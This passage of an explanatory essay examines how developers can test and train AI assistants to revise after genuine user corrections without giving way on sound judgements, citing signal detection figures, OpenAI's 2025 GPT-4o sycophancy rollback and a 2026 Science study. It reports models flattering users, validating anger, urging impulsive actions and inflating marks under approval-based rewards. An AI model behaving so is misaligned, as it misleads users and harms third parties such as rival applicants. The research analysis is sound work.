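| Model | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d') | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| B | 55% | 10% | 1.41 | 0.58 |

A negative c means the model revises readily, and a positive c means it tends not to revise. A therefore got its higher hit rate by revising more often in general. If the developer could get B to revise readily enough to reach 90 percent hits without changing its sensitivity, B would revise in about 45 percent of controls, compared with 60 percent for A.

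B still ignores 45 percent of the users it has misread, so it isn't necessarily the better assistant as it stands. If every error counts equally, A makes fewer errors than B whenever more than about 59 percent of the users who object have been misread. (This is where 0.90p + 0.40(1 − p) equals 0.55p + 0.90(1 − p), with p as the share of corrections that are warranted.) Nearly everyone who objects to a lecture about a toast has probably been misread, so A's readiness to revise would suit them. Committee members who object to a mark may have other reasons, and wrongly conceding to them does more harm. Lachenmaier and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where readiness to revise helped or hurt depending on how often the first answer had been right.

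A developer should therefore report the results for preferences and standards separately. A single average could hide that a model argues with users about what they meant but gives in to them on marks, when it should do the opposite.

One limit of this calculation is that a single pair of rates can't show whether the two curves differ in width. The developer can check by running the same dialogues with instructions that make the model more or less willing to revise, then plotting hits against false alarms. If B gets more hits than A at every false alarm rate, the ranking doesn't depend on the shape of the curves. Another limit is that z is infinite if a model revises in every dialogue of one kind, so analysts usually add a small amount to each count.

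The test also needs to be fairly large. With 100 dialogues of each kind, the difference of 0.38 between A and B has a standard error of about 0.30, so it could easily be due to chance. The developer would need about 250 dialogues of each kind per model to be reasonably confident that B is more sensitive.

Signal detection also can't determine which first replies were sound. The people who write the controls decide that, and they may build their own moral opinions into the test. They can reduce this risk by basing controls on published criteria, plain facts and serious dangers, and by dropping any on which reviewers disagree. But this removes many of the hard cases, such as the widow's will, so a good score is only weak evidence that a model handles those well.

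### Finding corrections in real conversations

Developers can also learn from users' corrections in the logs of millions of real conversations, but they have to find them first. Searching for phrases or asking a small model to label the logs misses many of these corrections.

Research on speech suggests that the sound of the voice and the surrounding talk might also help a model detect trouble. In *Mm, Wat?*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to find moments when a listener signalled trouble, as in "sorry again?", using recordings of 19 pairs of Dutch speakers describing odd geometric objects to each other. Combining both kinds of evidence with the words themselves, the detector reached an F1 score of 94.6 out of 100.

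The detector reached that score only when its input included the other speaker's response to the request. With only the request and the earlier turns, it scored 82.0 to 83.5. A developer sorting old logs can use that response, but an assistant in a live conversation can't, because it has to recognise the correction before it responds.

Typed messages also lack pauses and loudness, which were among the detector's most useful clues. The study used balanced data, in which requests for repair were about as common as other talk. If only one turn in twenty were such a request and the detector's error rates stayed the same, fewer than half of the turns it flagged would be real requests. The detector was also designed to find listeners who hadn't understood, not speakers who say "No, I mean". The study therefore supports looking at the turns on either side of a possible correction, but it doesn't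 provide a ready-made tool for finding one.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that missing a request for repair may disrupt a conversation more than a false alarm. That seems right if the assistant responds to an alarm only by rereading the request. But a false alarm may do more harm if it leads the assistant to raise an essay's mark.

### What a correction can teach a model

A correction such as "No, I mean by the published criteria" is more useful to a developer than a thumbs-down because it shows what the user wanted as well as that something went wrong. Together with the first two turns, it gives the developer a request, a bad reply and a description of a better one.

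Jin, Xu and colleagues, who counted follow-up messages in WildChat, also used such messages to train models. In one method, a model rewrites the unsatisfactory reply using the user's next message and is then trained to prefer the rewrite. In another, the reward depends on a profile of the user drawn from earlier conversations. Both methods beat strong baselines at following instructions and personalization.

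Liu, Zhang and Choi got more mixed results. They found that training on the content of users' feedback, and not just on whether it was negative, improved models' answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. The value of the feedback also depended heavily on the quality of the user's first prompt. Someone who begins with a vague request may correct the assistant just as vaguely. This is discouraging for normative instructions, which are often vague about the word that causes the misreading.

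Neither study tested corrections of moralizing or dismissal separately. Rewriting should work well in the toast example because the rewrite replaces a lecture with a toast, and a model trained on many such pairs should lecture less.

The same procedure goes wrong if the user was objecting to a sound answer. Suppose the assistant gives an essay 12 by the criteria and the user says, "That's too harsh, he worked so hard." The rewritten reply might raise the mark to 14. Training would then treat 14 as the better first answer, and the model would learn to inflate marks before anyone complained. Developers should therefore keep only the messages in which the user reports a real misunderstanding. This selection will be imperfect because it depends on judging whether the first reply was sound.

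Rewriting the first reply teaches a model to avoid misreadings, which is different from recovering from them. To teach recovery, the developer needs training examples that include the model's lecture, the user's correction, and a good response to that correction.

### How approval rewards giving way

Developers can more easily reward a model for responses that seem to please users, but a user who has talked the assistant into giving a higher mark may be just as pleased as one whose request it finally understood.

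Suppose users approve of 80 percent of responses that revise the first reply and 30 percent of those that don't, whether or not the revision was warranted. In a test with equal numbers of misreadings and controls, Model A revises 75 percent of the time and gets approval in 67.5 percent of dialogues. Model B revises 32.5 percent of the time and gets approval in about 46 percent. A model that gives in to every user, and so always revises, gets approval in 80 percent. Training on approval would therefore favour that model over A, and A over B. This remains true if users like warranted revisions more than unwarranted ones, as long as they prefer an unwarranted revision to none.

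In April 2025, OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model pandered to users by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

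OpenAI's checks before release hadn't stopped the update. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went with the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such a test.

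The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings alone did. OpenAI still regards them as useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the trial with users had the same weakness as a repair test without controls, because it could show that people liked the model's agreement but not whether the model should have agreed.

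OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may help when users come to regret a concession, but it won't help the other scholarship applicants, who never rate the conversation. The committee member may stay satisfied for years if the neighbour's son wins with an inflated mark.

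Experiments suggest that users' preference for agreement is widespread. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right, and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. Across the experiments, people still rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic models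 more and were more inclined to use them again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers may have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

The participants rated the models shortly after a single exchange, and the study didn't cover what happens when a user corrects a model. People who have just been misread may well value accuracy more. But given these results, approval is a poor guide in the controls, where a user is pushing against a sound judgement about their own conduct. Changing the tone is also unlikely to help, since in one experiment warm and machine-like sycophantic replies affected people's judgements about equally.

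### Rewarding both kinds of good response

A developer can avoid rewarding a model for simply giving in by training on both halves of the paired design. The model gains a point for correcting a misreading and loses one for abandoning a sound judgement. With equal numbers of the two kinds of case, the average reward is proportional to the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. That difference is 0.30 for Model A and 0.45 for Model B, and it is zero for a model that always revises or never does.

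The developer can change the weights where one error does more harm than another. Deducting an extra point for every wrongly changed mark would make the model more cautious about changing marks, but the same penalty would be inappropriate for toasts.

Training only against sycophancy would create the opposite problem. If the user is wrong to push in every example, the model can earn a perfect score by never changing its answer. It would then defend its lecture to the toast user as firmly as it defended the mark of 12. A release test needs controls to detect a model that gives way when the user is wrong, but a test made up only of controls would not detect a model that never gives way.

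Developers also shouldn't take fewer corrections as proof that training worked. Users may be correcting the model less because it understands them better, or because it has learned to dismiss their standards so agreeably that they no longer notice. Developers can use the paired test to distinguish these explanations if they keep its dialogues out of the training data and test the model on new topics. A model trained on toasts and scholarship essays should also be able to handle the clerk's request for a respectful letter to a judge.
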